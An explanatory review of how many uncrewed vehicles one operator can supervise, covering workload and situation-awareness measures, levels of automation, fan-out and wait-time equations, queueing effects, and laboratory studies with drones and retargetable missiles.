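# How many drones one person can supervise: operator-to-vehicle ratios, workload and rules for swarms

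## What an operator-to-vehicle ratio counts

An operator-to-vehicle ratio compares the number of people supervising uncrewed vehicles with the number of vehicles they supervise. Engineers write 1:N for a single operator, so 1:4 means one person with four drones, and m:N for a team of m people who share N vehicles. Armed forces and delivery companies want a large N, mostly because operators cost money and take time to train. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, trace part of this interest to a US Department of Defense roadmap for 2005 to 2030, which called for research into when a single pilot might control several aircraft at once.

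Researchers have since published limits ranging from about four vehicles to a hundred. At the low end, an attendee at a talk at the SciTech aerospace conference told the magazine Aerospace America that the speakers considered more than four aircraft per person problematic. At the high end, Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* summarises a trial for DARPA, the US military's research agency. But the supervisor's measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold, according to *GURU* (2026).

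Most of that gap comes from what the person had to do. Porat's group found a smaller gap in one laboratory, where experienced military drone operators used the same simulated control stations. Operators who only watched for technical faults could handle about 15 aircraft, while those who had to run the missions and the cameras managed three at most. Either figure could be reported as the number of drones one person can handle.

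### Supervision, workload, awareness and automation

An operator in a control room might supervise four surveillance drones over a river port. Each drone flies its own route and carries a camera. The operator has orders to report every vehicle that leaves a certain warehouse and to follow any white van.

This is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for automated vehicles, watches them and steps in when needed, but does not steer them continuously. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, follow the engineer Thomas Sheridan in dividing the work into five roles. The operator plans the four routes, instructs the software to fly them, monitors the flights, intervenes when a drone strays, and learns from the sortie before planning another. Because the roles affect each other, a careless plan means more monitoring and intervening later,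 even with the same four drones.

Workload is how much of a person's limited mental and physical capacity a task takes up. Hooey, Kaber and colleagues (2017), in *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, separate the mental effort of perceiving (spotting a van in the video), processing (working out whether it is the right van) and responding (sending a drone after it). They say workload depends on the task, the conditions and the operator's skill. Fog over the port raises workload without changing N, as does replacing a veteran with a novice. Both too much workload (overload) and too little (underload) harm performance. Hooey and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to draw the boundaries of overload and underload objectively, which matters for anyone writing a workload limit into a rule.

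The standard account of situation awareness, from the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: noticing what matters, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. The port operator notices that one drone's battery is down to 20 per cent, understands that the drone cannot finish its circuit and still return to base, and anticipates that the rear gate of the warehouse will soon be out of view. An operator can read every battery gauge correctly and still fail to anticipate losing sight of the gate.

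The level of automation describes how much the machine decides and does before a person must choose, approve or veto. Chen and colleagues use a common ten-step scale, which is easiest to follow with the white van:

- At level 1 the operator gets no help and picks the drone that will follow the van.
- At levels 2 to 4 the software lists all the options, then a few, then a single suggestion.
- At level 5 the software sends the suggested drone once the operator approves.
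- At level 6 it sends the drone unless the operator vetoes within a set time.
- From level 7 upwards the drone simply goes, and the operator hears about it afterwards, or only on request, or only if the software is set to report it. At level 10 the software ignores the operator altogether.

An operator who is too busy to answer holds up the mission at level 5 but lets the action go ahead at level 6. Higher levels free the operator's time and so allow a larger N, but Chen and colleagues warn that at the top of the scale the operator only keeps watch, and people in that role grow complacent and make mistakes.

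### How researchers measure the operator

The most widely used workload measure is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. After a trial, the operator rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The questionnaire is cheap, and the ratings come from the person who did the work. Its main weakness is that one score for a whole trial cannot distinguish a couple of bad minutes from steady strain throughout. *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, by Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, describes a delivery-drone simulation in which each run of about 15 minutes contained two sudden airspace closures, but the pilots filled in the questionnaire only once, at the end.

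Workload ratings also depend on what the raters were asked to do. In *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues showed ten people with drone experience videos of six and of twelve delivery drones. Mean workload was 8.81 for six drones and 10.26 for twelve, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.061). This result does not rule out a real increase, because the participants only watched the drones, the sample was small, and six drones may already have been too many. One participant called four "the cutoff".

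Secondary tasks measure workload closer to the moment it occurs. The experimenter gives the port operator an extra task, such as answering radio calls, and takes slow or missed answers as a sign that the drones have used up the operator's spare capacity. Moore, Ivie and colleagues (2014) write in *Modeling Human Workload in Unmanned Aerial Systems* that this method shows changes over time in finer detail but explains little about what in the task caused a peak. The extra task also adds work, and some operators will keep up with it at the expense of the drones.

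Physiological sensors record heart rate, pupil size or brain activity continuously, without interrupting the operator. But heat, fear and physical effort also raise the pulse, and pupils respond to the brightness of the screen. Readings therefore need a baseline for each person, and even then they can't identify what caused a change.

Experimenters measure situation awareness with freeze-and-ask probes. They stop the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator questions such as where the second drone is, which battery is lowest and which camera will lose sight of the gate first. They then check the answers against the simulator's log. The method can cover all three levels of awareness, but it depends on memory, so an operator who never memorised the battery figure because they knew exactly where to find it scores badly. It also works only in simulation, because a real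 aircraft can't be paused in flight.

The remaining measure is task performance, such as vans missed, seconds to detect a fault, or collisions. It doesn't capture how much spare capacity a person has. Someone at the edge of their capacity and someone with plenty to spare can both score perfectly until one more thing goes wrong.

These measures often diverge. *Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review* (Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton, 2012), which covered 53 works for the Canadian defence department, found that adding vehicles generally raised workload and lowered situation awareness but had an inconsistent effect on performance. In one of Porat's comparisons, for example, six experienced operators watched a building with two drones, either alone or in pairs. The pairs found the job calm to the point of boredom, while the lone operators found it challenging but not overloading. Yet both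 groups missed 2 per cent of the vehicles leaving the building, and their rates for other kinds of miss were within a percentage point of each other. The lone operators made fewer duplicate reports (5 per cent against 15) because they had no partner to coordinate with.

Operators can mask a rising workload for a while by working harder or quietly lowering their standards. When the same group gave single operators four video feeds, some watched three or fewer and neglected the rest, so for them the nominal 1:4 ratio was closer to 1:3. Performance can also fall when workload is low, because a bored operator stops looking. A study that reports only one of these measures therefore doesn't show whether its operators supervised N vehicles comfortably, could barely keep up, or weren't supervising all of them.

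### People and vehicles that the ratio leaves out

The "1" in 1:N usually means the person at the controls. Hancock, Mouloua and colleagues (2007), in *Provocation*, observed that it took a team to launch, control, direct, recover and maintain a single drone, while designers hoped for four drones per operator in the near term and perhaps hundreds one day. Ten years later, Hooey and colleagues still described the large Predator as a vehicle that needs several operators, and its successor, the Reaper, flies with a pilot and a sensor operator. Small drones have teams too. In the wilderness-search system that Moore and colleagues modelled, one person operated the aircraft, another analysed the video and a mission manager dealt with the wider search. Describing that system as 1:1 would count only the aircraft's operator and leave out the other two people.

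Experiments can also leave people out of the ratio. Chandarana's pilots each supervised 12 simulated drones, a nominal ratio of 1:12. Because of COVID-19 restrictions, they worked over a video link and spoke their commands to a researcher, who carried them out. The team recognised that this split the workload between two people and collected questionnaire scores from both.

Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who studied rescue robots in the field, started from the opposite end. Research on human-robot interaction, they complained in 2010, often ignored safety and took low human-to-robot ratios to be desirable in themselves, a criticism that *Gnirut* (2018) repeats. Their own formula for a safe ratio begins with everyone the work might need:

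$$N_{\text{humans}} = N_{\text{vehicles}} + N_{\text{payloads}} + 1$$

The formula assigns one pilot to each vehicle, one specialist to each payload (such as a camera), and one more person to the safety of the whole team. For the river port, with four drones and four cameras, that makes 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 people. This is a starting point, and designers may merge or automate roles where they can show that this is safe. The formula is useful because anyone who proposes to run the port at 1:4 has to account for the other eight jobs. It is much less useful for a swarm, a group of vehicles that coordinate among themselves and can take commands as a group, because it assumes that every vehicle needs a pilot until someone shows otherwise.

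N may be misleading too. In Chandarana's study, each airspace closure affected only two or four of the 12 drones, and the rest flew on without help. The time a pilot took to send the first new route appeared in the best statistical model for each of the four rating scales the team could predict, while the number of affected drones appeared in only one. This is only suggestive, because the usable data came from ten pilots and the models were roughly 64 to 76 per cent accurate. But it fits a finding presented to a NASA working group in 2025 and reported by Commercial UAV News that communication demands drove operators' workload more than the number of aircraft did.

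### Four jobs that all go by the name of control

"Controlling N drones" can mean steering them, giving them tasks, monitoring them for faults, or deciding on attacks. Porat and colleagues borrow a model of nested control loops that separates the first three. Keeping the aircraft stable is the innermost loop, navigation comes next, and managing the mission and its cameras is the outermost. Checking the vehicles' health spans all three loops. One person can handle several vehicles only if automation takes over the inner loops.

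**Steering** uses up an operator's attention fastest. Porat's group tested this with a ground robot that patrolled a border fence at 7 km/h. When one person drove and another watched the fence, they took an average of 4 seconds to identify an obstacle and missed 3 per cent of obstacles. When one person did both jobs, identification took 7 seconds and 6 per cent were missed. Only six people took part in the two-person test and three in the one-person test, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the lone operators were struggling at a ratio of 1:1.

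**Tasking** means telling vehicles where to go and what to look at. In one experiment, ten operators followed a moving car through a simulated city, using a single drone and, separately, a linked pair in which the second drone positioned itself around the first. The order varied between participants. Operators kept the car locked in view 42 per cent of the time with the pair and 31 per cent with the single drone. The researchers then gave the same operators three separate video feeds and asked them to guard a building, track a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven of the ten gave up before the end. The linked pair had helped because both drones shared one task and needed one set of commands. The later limit of three came only after the designers had added tools that automated some of the camera work.

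**Monitoring for faults** produced the figure of 15, and the route to it is instructive. Five operators began with five drones and a paper checklist. Checking one drone took 5 minutes, and they could not imagine adding a sixth. The designers then put all the drones on screen together and added automatic warning flags, after which operators spotted most faults in about 5 seconds and could watch ten drones just as well. With simpler icons they reached 15 to 17. But when the designers added graphs that helped operators trace the source of a fault, the number fell back to ten, because operators now spent time on diagnosis. The people were the same and the job was still called monitoring. (They had also had months of practice by then, since the same five men went through every version, so the gains do not belong to the displays alone.)

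**Deciding on attacks** is a separate task. An engagement decision is a decision to attack a particular target, or to approve or stop an attack that the machine proposes. None of Porat's tests included one. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people redirected missiles in flight, and performance held steady with up to 16 missiles. Under time pressure, participants often chose a missile that was good enough rather than the best one. But they were only choosing which missile to send to a target, whereas a soldier deciding on an attack must judge whether the white van at the port is a lawful target. Better displays may speed up the search for a faulty engine, but they do much less to shorten the time it takes to find out who is in the van. If three drones propose three attacks in the same minute, the operator has 20 seconds for each.

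## The fan-out equation and the cost of waiting

Splitting a minute among three drones gives a crude limit on how many one person can handle. The field's best-known formula takes a similar approach, comparing how long a vehicle can operate alone with how long the operator needs to help it. Olsen and Goodrich called the result fan-out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003).

### From neglect time to fan-out

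A robot left alone works well for a while, then hits an obstacle, drifts off course or runs out of instructions. Olsen and Goodrich plot its effectiveness against the time since the user last paid attention to it, and mark the lowest effectiveness the user will accept. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot's effectiveness takes to fall to that level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the user then needs to bring it back up.

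Suppose each drone over the river port has a neglect time of 240 seconds and an interaction time of 30. A full cycle lasts 270 seconds, and the operator is busy with that drone for 30 of them. Olsen and Goodrich call this share the robot's attention demand (RAD):

$$RAD = \frac{IT}{IT + NT} = \frac{30}{270} = \frac{1}{9}$$

If one drone takes up a ninth of the operator's time, nine drones take up all of it. Fan-out (FO) is therefore the reciprocal:

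$$FO = \frac{1}{RAD} = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1 = \frac{240}{30} + 1 = 9$$

While the first drone flies alone for 240 seconds, the operator has time for eight 30-second interactions with other drones. The "+1" in the fan-out equation is the first drone.

Designers can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time, but a higher fan-out does not always mean a better system. A slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it also takes longer to reach its target. Olsen and Goodrich also imagine a robot that accepts orders in formal logic, which might run unattended for a long time, but writing the orders could take so long that the user gains nothing.

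Interaction time is also hard to measure because most of it is thinking. The user has to choose which robot to help, work out what has happened to it, plan what it should do, and turn the plan into commands. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots, and Olsen and Goodrich expected catching up on each robot's situation to take more effort too. They thought this catching up was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. An interaction time measured with one drone will therefore be too short for nine. If it rises from 30 seconds to 40, the port's fan-out drops from nine to seven.

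Software can choose what the operator looks at, with mixed results. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security system that shows the guard whichever camera has picked up the most movement, so in a windstorm the guard sees a lot of waving trees.

### Where to set the threshold

Neglect time also depends on the minimum performance considered acceptable. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) measured how quickly performance falls under neglect. Forty student volunteers guided simulated robots through mazes while arithmetic problems and a second robot distracted them for set periods. After 30 seconds of neglect, robots following a list of waypoints were still working at about 40 per cent of capacity. Robots that needed a joystick, or a new instruction at each junction, had fallen to or near zero.

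The same waypoint robot therefore has a neglect time of more than 30 seconds if the operator accepts 30 per cent of capacity, and less than 30 seconds if the operator insists on 50 per cent. Every published fan-out figure depends on this choice of threshold, even if the threshold isn't stated. Crandall and colleagues based theirs on average performance, but suggest that some tasks may need a different standard, such as 90 per cent confidence that the robot won't fail. An average seems a poor standard for an armed drone, because good flying doesn't make up for an attack on the wrong van.

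The team repeated the measurements with eight users and a real robot in a condemned building. The robot misjudged its own position, so waypoints that users placed on the map did not always match the intended spot on the floor. Waypoint control still tolerated neglect better than junction-by-junction instructions, but it was no longer better in every respect, as it had been in simulation. Neglect times measured in a simulator may well be too long.

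### Measuring activity

When Olsen and Wood tested the equation in *Fan-out* (2004), the first problem they found was with neglect time. They had measured it by placing simulated robots at random points, giving them random goals and timing how long they ran before stopping. These times were much longer than the neglect times they saw when people used the robots. Users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end. They also set short, safe goals because they did not trust the robot with long ones, and they often watched a robot while it was moving well.

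Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time (AT), which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their version of the equation is

$$FO = \frac{AT}{IT}, \qquad AT = O \times IT + NT$$

where O is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is also working. A robot that keeps moving while the user instructs it has O = 1, and the formula turns back into NT/IT + 1. A robot that stands still during instructions has O = 0, which leaves NT/IT, or eight drones at the port.

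To measure fan-out directly, the researchers gave each person 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and measured the average number that were moving. Some of the first participants made little effort and just collected their fee, so the researchers switched to races with cash prizes. In each of the first two competitions, eight people ran eight races each, searching mazes for ten targets. They used three types of robot: the simplest stopped at any obstacle, the second bounced off and carried on, and the third planned a path around obstacles within its sensor range. All three had the same controls, so if the equation was right, dividing activity time by fan-out should give about the same interaction effort for each type.

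| Robot type | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Interaction effort, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Interaction effort, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 3.06 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 2.77 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 2.88 | 9.09 | 2.69 |

The effort figures did not differ significantly between robot types, which supports the equation. The table also shows that a fan-out figure means little without its setting. Reducing the number of obstacles raised the fan-out of the planning robots from about five per person to nine, with no change to the robots or the screen.

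The equation fitted less well elsewhere. On a smaller display that forced users to scroll, effort rose by 25 to 46 per cent, and the simple robots no longer matched the other two types. Their fan-out had dropped to 1.12, so users were more or less driving one robot rather than supervising several. When the researchers sped up the bouncing robots fivefold in another competition, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 and effort from 3.51 to 2.53. This fits the idea that each interaction takes less effort when there are fewer robots to keep track of.

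These results are limited because Olsen and Wood never measured interaction time directly. They calculated effort from the equation they were testing, so the steady values show that the equation is consistent, but not how long users spent thinking. They also counted a robot as effective whenever it moved, and their robots never crashed, which probably made users trust them more than they would trust real ones.

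### Three ways a vehicle ends up waiting

The original equation assumes that every vehicle gets help the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out that people solve complex problems one at a time and sometimes do not notice a problem at all. They identified three sources of the resulting wait time.

A drone waits during the interaction, while the operator diagnoses the problem, decides what to do and sends the command. This wait includes reorientation, since an operator who has just been following the white van needs a moment to recall what the drone at the rear gate was doing. A drone also waits in a queue when the operator is busy with another one, and it waits when the operator has lost situation awareness and does not realise that it needs help. This last delay can run from seconds to minutes,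 and boredom can cause it as easily as overload.

Cummings and Mitchell leave the first delay inside interaction time, partly because cursor movements could not show them where reorientation ended and problem-solving began. The other two make up a new term, WT, in the revised equation:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

For the port, 30 seconds of waiting per interaction gives

$$FO = \frac{240}{30 + 30} + 1 = 5$$

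The estimate falls from nine drones to five, although the drones are just as capable and the operator fixes each problem just as quickly. Another 30 seconds of waiting would lower it to about 3.7.

Cummings and Mitchell ran a simulated strike mission against enemy air defences to find out how long such waits last. Twelve people, a mix of students, officer trainees and serving military personnel, each supervised four drones. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones in service. Each flew two half-hour missions, one with seven events that called for a new plan and one with thirteen.

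The participants worked at four levels of automation, three people to each:

- The manual display listed targets and times in a table.
- The passive display showed the same information as a coloured timeline.
- The active display also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule.
- The super-active display had the timeline, and its software armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

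Lost situation awareness caused 63 per cent of all wait time in the easier mission and 72 per cent in the harder one. On average it accounted for 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 82 for interaction and 35 for queues. Including the harder mission's waits in the equation reduced predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display, with the smallest drop for the super-active display.

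The active display backfired because its users fixated on perfecting the schedule, following one computer suggestion after another, and lost track of drones that needed attention. Queues built up late in the mission, when several difficult replans arrived together. Under the revised equation, their capacity was below the four drones they had.

With only three people per display, the ranking of the displays is uncertain. The level of automation had no significant overall effect on lost-awareness time (p = 0.144), and the standard deviation of that time, 240 seconds, was nearly as large as its average. The finding that lost awareness dominated is better supported because it appeared in both missions, but it depends on how the researchers measured it. They recorded lost awareness whenever a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing at the controls, which would have included times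 when the operator was studying the map or thinking hard. The experiment also never varied the number of drones, so the drops of 36 to 67 per cent are changes in a calculated limit, not an observed one.

The super-active result needs particular care when applied to armed drones. Software that fires unless someone objects saves time, but the equation has no term for whether the operator looked at the target before the 30 seconds ran out. A system can therefore increase its fan-out by removing human judgement from the decision to fire.

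### A test against real team sizes

Crandall and Cummings varied the number of vehicles in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007). Twelve people, most of them students, guided teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a maze. Each session lasted eight minutes, and any robot still inside the maze at the end was lost. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a named city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying something in a video feed.

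The number of objects collected levelled off at six robots, while robot losses rose noticeably between four and six. The best team size was therefore four to six, depending on how much a lost robot matters compared with a collected object. The larger teams brought out only about three more objects than teams of two, though they reached objects deeper in the maze.

The researchers then checked whether four published methods could have predicted that range from a single team size, and none did so consistently. The original equation gave higher estimates when its data came from sessions with more robots, because neglect periods were longer in those sessions. People with two robots had spare time and adjusted the routes, which cut each neglect period short, while people with eight let the robots run. Participants also got worse at choosing which robot to help next as the team grew, which the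 original equation doesn't account for.

The version with wait times gave much steadier answers, but they were too low. One likely reason is that its denominator counts each drone's wait as operator time, as if the operator were idle. That is roughly right when a drone waits because the operator has lost awareness of the situation. But when a drone waits in a queue, the operator is busy with another drone, whose interaction time the equation has already counted. Cummings and Mitchell intended their formula as a conservative upper limit and warned against treating it as an exact prediction, but it is hard to call it an upper limit when people can exceed it in a test.

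### Why averages mislead when several drones call at once

At a fan-out of nine, no drone at the port has to wait if one needs help every 30 seconds, just as the operator finishes with the previous one. If all nine need help at once, the last waits four minutes and the average wait is two. If neglect times never varied, this would happen only once, because helping the drones one by one would space them out for the next round. Real neglect times vary, so the drones keep bunching up.

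*Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* describes independent robots that can signal for help as a queue, with the operator as the server. Standard queueing theory then shows that variation causes waiting and idle time that the averages alone don't predict. Suppose neglect and interaction times vary randomly (following exponential distributions) around the same averages of 240 and 30 seconds. With nine drones, a request waits about 57 seconds on average, yet the operator is idle about 17 per cent of the time because requests come in bunches with quiet spells between them.

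The order in which the operator helps the drones also affects their total downtime. In *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control* (2006), Mau and Dolan give an example in which two robots need help at the same moment, one for 10 units of time and the other for 5. If the operator takes the long job first, the robots are out of action for 10 and 15 units, a total of 25. Taking the short job first reduces the total to 20, with one robot out of action for 5 units and the other for 15.

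If the second call comes while the operator is already at work, Mau and Dolan's rule is to switch only when

$$a_1 > a_2 + 2\Delta t$$

where a₁ is the length of the current job, a₂ the length of the new one and Δt the time between the two calls. With jobs of 10 and 7 and a gap of 2, the right-hand side is 11, so the operator should carry on. The gap counts double because an interrupted job has to start again from the beginning. The operator loses the time already spent, and the first robot has been out of action for all of it.

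The rule depends on each robot correctly estimating how long its own problem will take to fix, and on the operator following the list. It also gives every task equal priority. That may be reasonable for planetary rovers, Mau and Dolan's main example, but with armed drones the operator would answer a trivial question before a serious one that takes longer.

Mau's later thesis, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* (2007), seems to contradict Cummings and Mitchell. In simulation, the largest team one person could manage always equalled or exceeded fan-out. Mau argues that fan-out describes an ideal average case, so in practice it is a lower bound on maximum team size, although earlier researchers had treated it as an upper bound.

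The port example suggests how both results can hold. The operator of nine drones is idle for a sixth of the time, so a few more drones would fill that time. With twelve, the average number flying their routes unaided rises from 6.6 to 7.6, but the average wait nearly doubles, to about 110 seconds. A survey company would probably accept that trade-off, but a commander whose drones are waiting for permission to attack, or for an order to stop, might not. Mau's evidence also comes from mathematics and simulation, which model the human as a resource that works through scheduled tasks and does not overlook a drone in trouble. When Cummings and Mitchell measured people, overlooked drones were the largest source of delay.

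Adding operators may also help. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, 2010) found signs that spare capacity emerges when several operators coordinate, so an m:N team's capacity may not be simply m times one person's fan-out.

### The operator's estimate of the machine

Olsen and Wood's users stepped in early because they did not trust their robots, and Crandall and Cummings's users did so because they had nothing else to do. In both cases, neglect time depended on what the robot could do and on what the person chose to do. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates these factors, using one quantity for how long the robot can operate by itself and another for how long the human thinks it can.

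The robot's ability sets an upper limit, called potential fan-out. Actual fan-out drops further below that limit as the operator's estimate of how long the robot can work unattended becomes less accurate. At the port, a drone might work unattended for 240 seconds while a cautious operator checks it every 120. Putting 120 seconds into the original equation gives 120/30 + 1 = 5, so the operator's caution lowers fan-out by as many drones as the 30 seconds of waiting did. An operator who expects the same drone to last six minutes returns two minutes after it has stopped working.

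*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes the simulated escape rooms that the researchers built to measure both quantities. A player sends robots to find keys and carry them to locks before time runs out. In the first version, the player estimates during each interaction how long the robot will work alone, and then cannot watch it continuously. The software calculates the actual time from the robot's speed and the distance it has to cover. It also records how many robots are active each second, counting any activity as good enough, the same shortcut Olsen and Wood took.

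In the validation study, the new model predicted actual fan-out more accurately than the two most common older models, which both overestimated it. A follow-up, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), confirmed the improvement in a second test environment with more uncertainty. This is a reason to distrust older fan-out figures, but no standard percentage can correct them, because the error depends on how badly a particular operator misjudges a particular machine. Teaching operators when to leave the drones alone could therefore raise actual fan-out without any change to the drones.

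### Which assumptions a swarm breaks

All of these formulas need a known performance threshold, and most of them treat the vehicles as independent. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent only if no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. They also tested robots that were not independent, using measurements from 13 people to predict how 24 others would do with teams of three robots, any of which could collect any goal. The predictions were mostly close, but in complex mazes with the less autonomous robots, people finished much faster than predicted. They had spread the robots out, waited for goals to appear nearby and ignored whichever robot had nothing to do.

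Drones in a coordinated swarm depend on each other by design. If one drone's battery runs low, another takes over its stretch of the port without the operator's help, so one drone's neglect time is a poor guide to how long the group can manage alone. Dependence can also make things worse, because one bad order or shared software fault may affect every drone at once, and the fan-out equation models a series of small failures rather than a single large one.

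The performance threshold also becomes harder to define for a swarm. A swarm of fifty drones can lose three and still watch the whole port, so the threshold has to apply to the group. Someone must then decide what the group is required to do, which might be to cover the port or to keep every drone away from the hospital. One drone could violate the second requirement while the swarm's average performance stayed excellent.

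Swarms also do away with one-to-one interaction. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), who worked with humanoid soccer robots, noted in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the equation has the operator switching from one robot to the next in sequence, and that it leaves out false alarms. An operator who commands a whole group does not switch between robots in this way. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, extends the new model to group commands and finds that they allow larger teams but give the operator less insight into and control over each member. Adding robots usually stops helping at some point, but some tasks may have no such limit. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports tasks with no plateau, even with robots that had no autonomy.

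Engagement decisions still queue when an operator commands drones as a group. If five drones in a swarm of fifty find vans that might be lawful targets, those five must wait their turn for the operator's decision or act without it.

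## Laboratory tests with four to sixteen vehicles

The most direct way to find an operator's limit is to add vehicles until performance drops. Cummings and Guerlain published the best-known experiment of this kind, which used cruise missiles, in 2007. Later researchers still cite their figure of twelve vehicles per operator, including Porat and colleagues, whose own limit was three.

### Redirecting missiles in flight

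Older Tomahawk missiles flew to the target the crew had chosen before launch. The Tactical Tomahawk can receive new coordinates in flight, so someone has to watch the missiles and decide which one to divert when plans change. Cummings and Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel on a simulation of this job, with 8, 12 or 16 missiles.

Cummings (2004) describes the workstation in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*. One screen showed the missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar for each missile's launch, impact and remaining fuel. The other had a chat window and showed which missiles could still change course and where they could go. When a retargeting order arrived, the controller compared the candidates and picked one, following set rules of engagement and orders from superiors. The controller also answered questions over chat, such as how many missiles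 would have hit their targets by a certain time. Response time measured workload, and accuracy measured situation awareness.

*Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. New targets appeared every four minutes in the slower scenario and every two minutes in the faster one. The paper's chart has 13 or 14 people for each combination of missile count and pace, which suggests that each person was tested with only one number of missiles but at both paces.

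Controllers with 16 missiles did significantly worse on three performance measures than those with 8 or 12, and the time they spent on tasks reached its ceiling. Twelve was the largest number tested that people managed without a measurable drop in performance. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' review reported that performance held steady with up to 16 missiles.

Doubling the rate of new targets did not noticeably change the number of missiles at which people began to struggle. If the number of requests were the only problem, that number should have been lower at the faster pace. Each decision may also get harder with more missiles, because there are more candidates to compare. But the experiment tested only three fleet sizes, so a shift from, say, 15 missiles to 13 would not have shown up.

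The evidence on situation awareness is weaker. The 2007 results include a significant loss of awareness at 16 missiles, but Cummings had earlier reported no significant difference between workload levels. Possible explanations were that the questions were not sensitive enough or that the chat window itself made people lose track of the missiles.

The instructions made chat the lowest priority, yet many people answered every question before turning to an urgent retargeting. Cummings classed people as fixated if they were still replying to a message ten seconds after a retargeting alert. Fixation was correlated with lower overall scores (r = −0.29, p = 0.008), although it accounted for less than a tenth of the variation and the analysis was exploratory. Chat, rather than the missiles, may therefore have caused some of the lost performance. A real controller would face the same distraction,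 since Navy ships already relied on chat during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The figure of twelve also depends on how little the controllers had to do for each missile. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) note in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* that software handled all the flying and navigation. They add that a fast, one-way missile leaves little time or fuel for anything beyond choosing its goal.

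### The 70 per cent threshold

Utilisation is the share of available time the operator spends on tasks. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance falls markedly once utilisation passes about 70 per cent, and suggested that this threshold could help predict how many operators other systems need.

It may seem odd that someone with nearly a third of their time free is overloaded. The reason is the same bunching of requests that kept the port's nine drones waiting. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies randomly, the average wait before the operator gets to a request is

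$$W = S \times \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

where S is the average length of a job and ρ is utilisation. If jobs take 30 seconds on average, the wait is 30 seconds at 50 per cent utilisation, 70 seconds at 70 per cent and 170 seconds at 85 per cent. Schmidt's 1978 simulations of air traffic control showed a similar pattern, with delays growing rapidly as controllers went from 65 to 75 per cent busy.

Nothing special happens at exactly 70 per cent in this formula. The wait grows faster and faster, and the point where it becomes unacceptable depends on how long a request can safely wait. The growth is also gentler when one person has a fixed set of vehicles, because a drone that is already waiting can't make another request. Here are the figures for the port, with the same average neglect time of 240 seconds and interaction time of 30 seconds as before:

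| Drones | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61% | 25 seconds |
| 7 | 69% | 34 seconds |
| 8 | 76% | 44 seconds |
| 9 | 83% | 57 seconds |

The 70 per cent rule would allow seven drones, two fewer than the original fan-out equation allows. An eighth drone adds about ten seconds to the average wait, which could be trivial for a survey but serious for an order to stop an attack.

Cummings and Mitchell call utilisation a gross measure. In their experiment, the largest source of delay was operators not realising that a drone needed help. An operator who doesn't notice has low utilisation while the drone waits, so low utilisation is poor evidence that an operator is coping. High utilisation is more informative, but it depends on what the experimenter counts as being busy.

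### Adding a few drones at a time

Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre (2004), in *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles*, compared three drones with five. Earlier researchers had compared two with four on the same simulator and found no significant difference, except in combination with other variables. Nelson's group first trained 24 US Air Force Academy cadets until each could do every task perfectly. Each cadet then did one eight-minute trial with three drones and one with five, in varied order.

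The cadets' first priority was to identify unknown aircraft by clicking on them and typing a code word. Their second was to accept or reject new routes that the software proposed, and their third was to pick out enemy tanks in the drones' images. They also had to respond within ten seconds when a warning light turned yellow, and remember which symbols had appeared on the map.

| Measure | Three drones | Five drones |
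|---|---|---|
| Enemy tanks correctly targeted | 92% | 92% |
| Warning lights handled correctly | 91% | 71% |
| Time to accept or reject a route | 6.1 seconds | 7.7 seconds |
| Time to identify an unknown aircraft | 8.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds |
| Workload rating | 4.17 | 6.96 |

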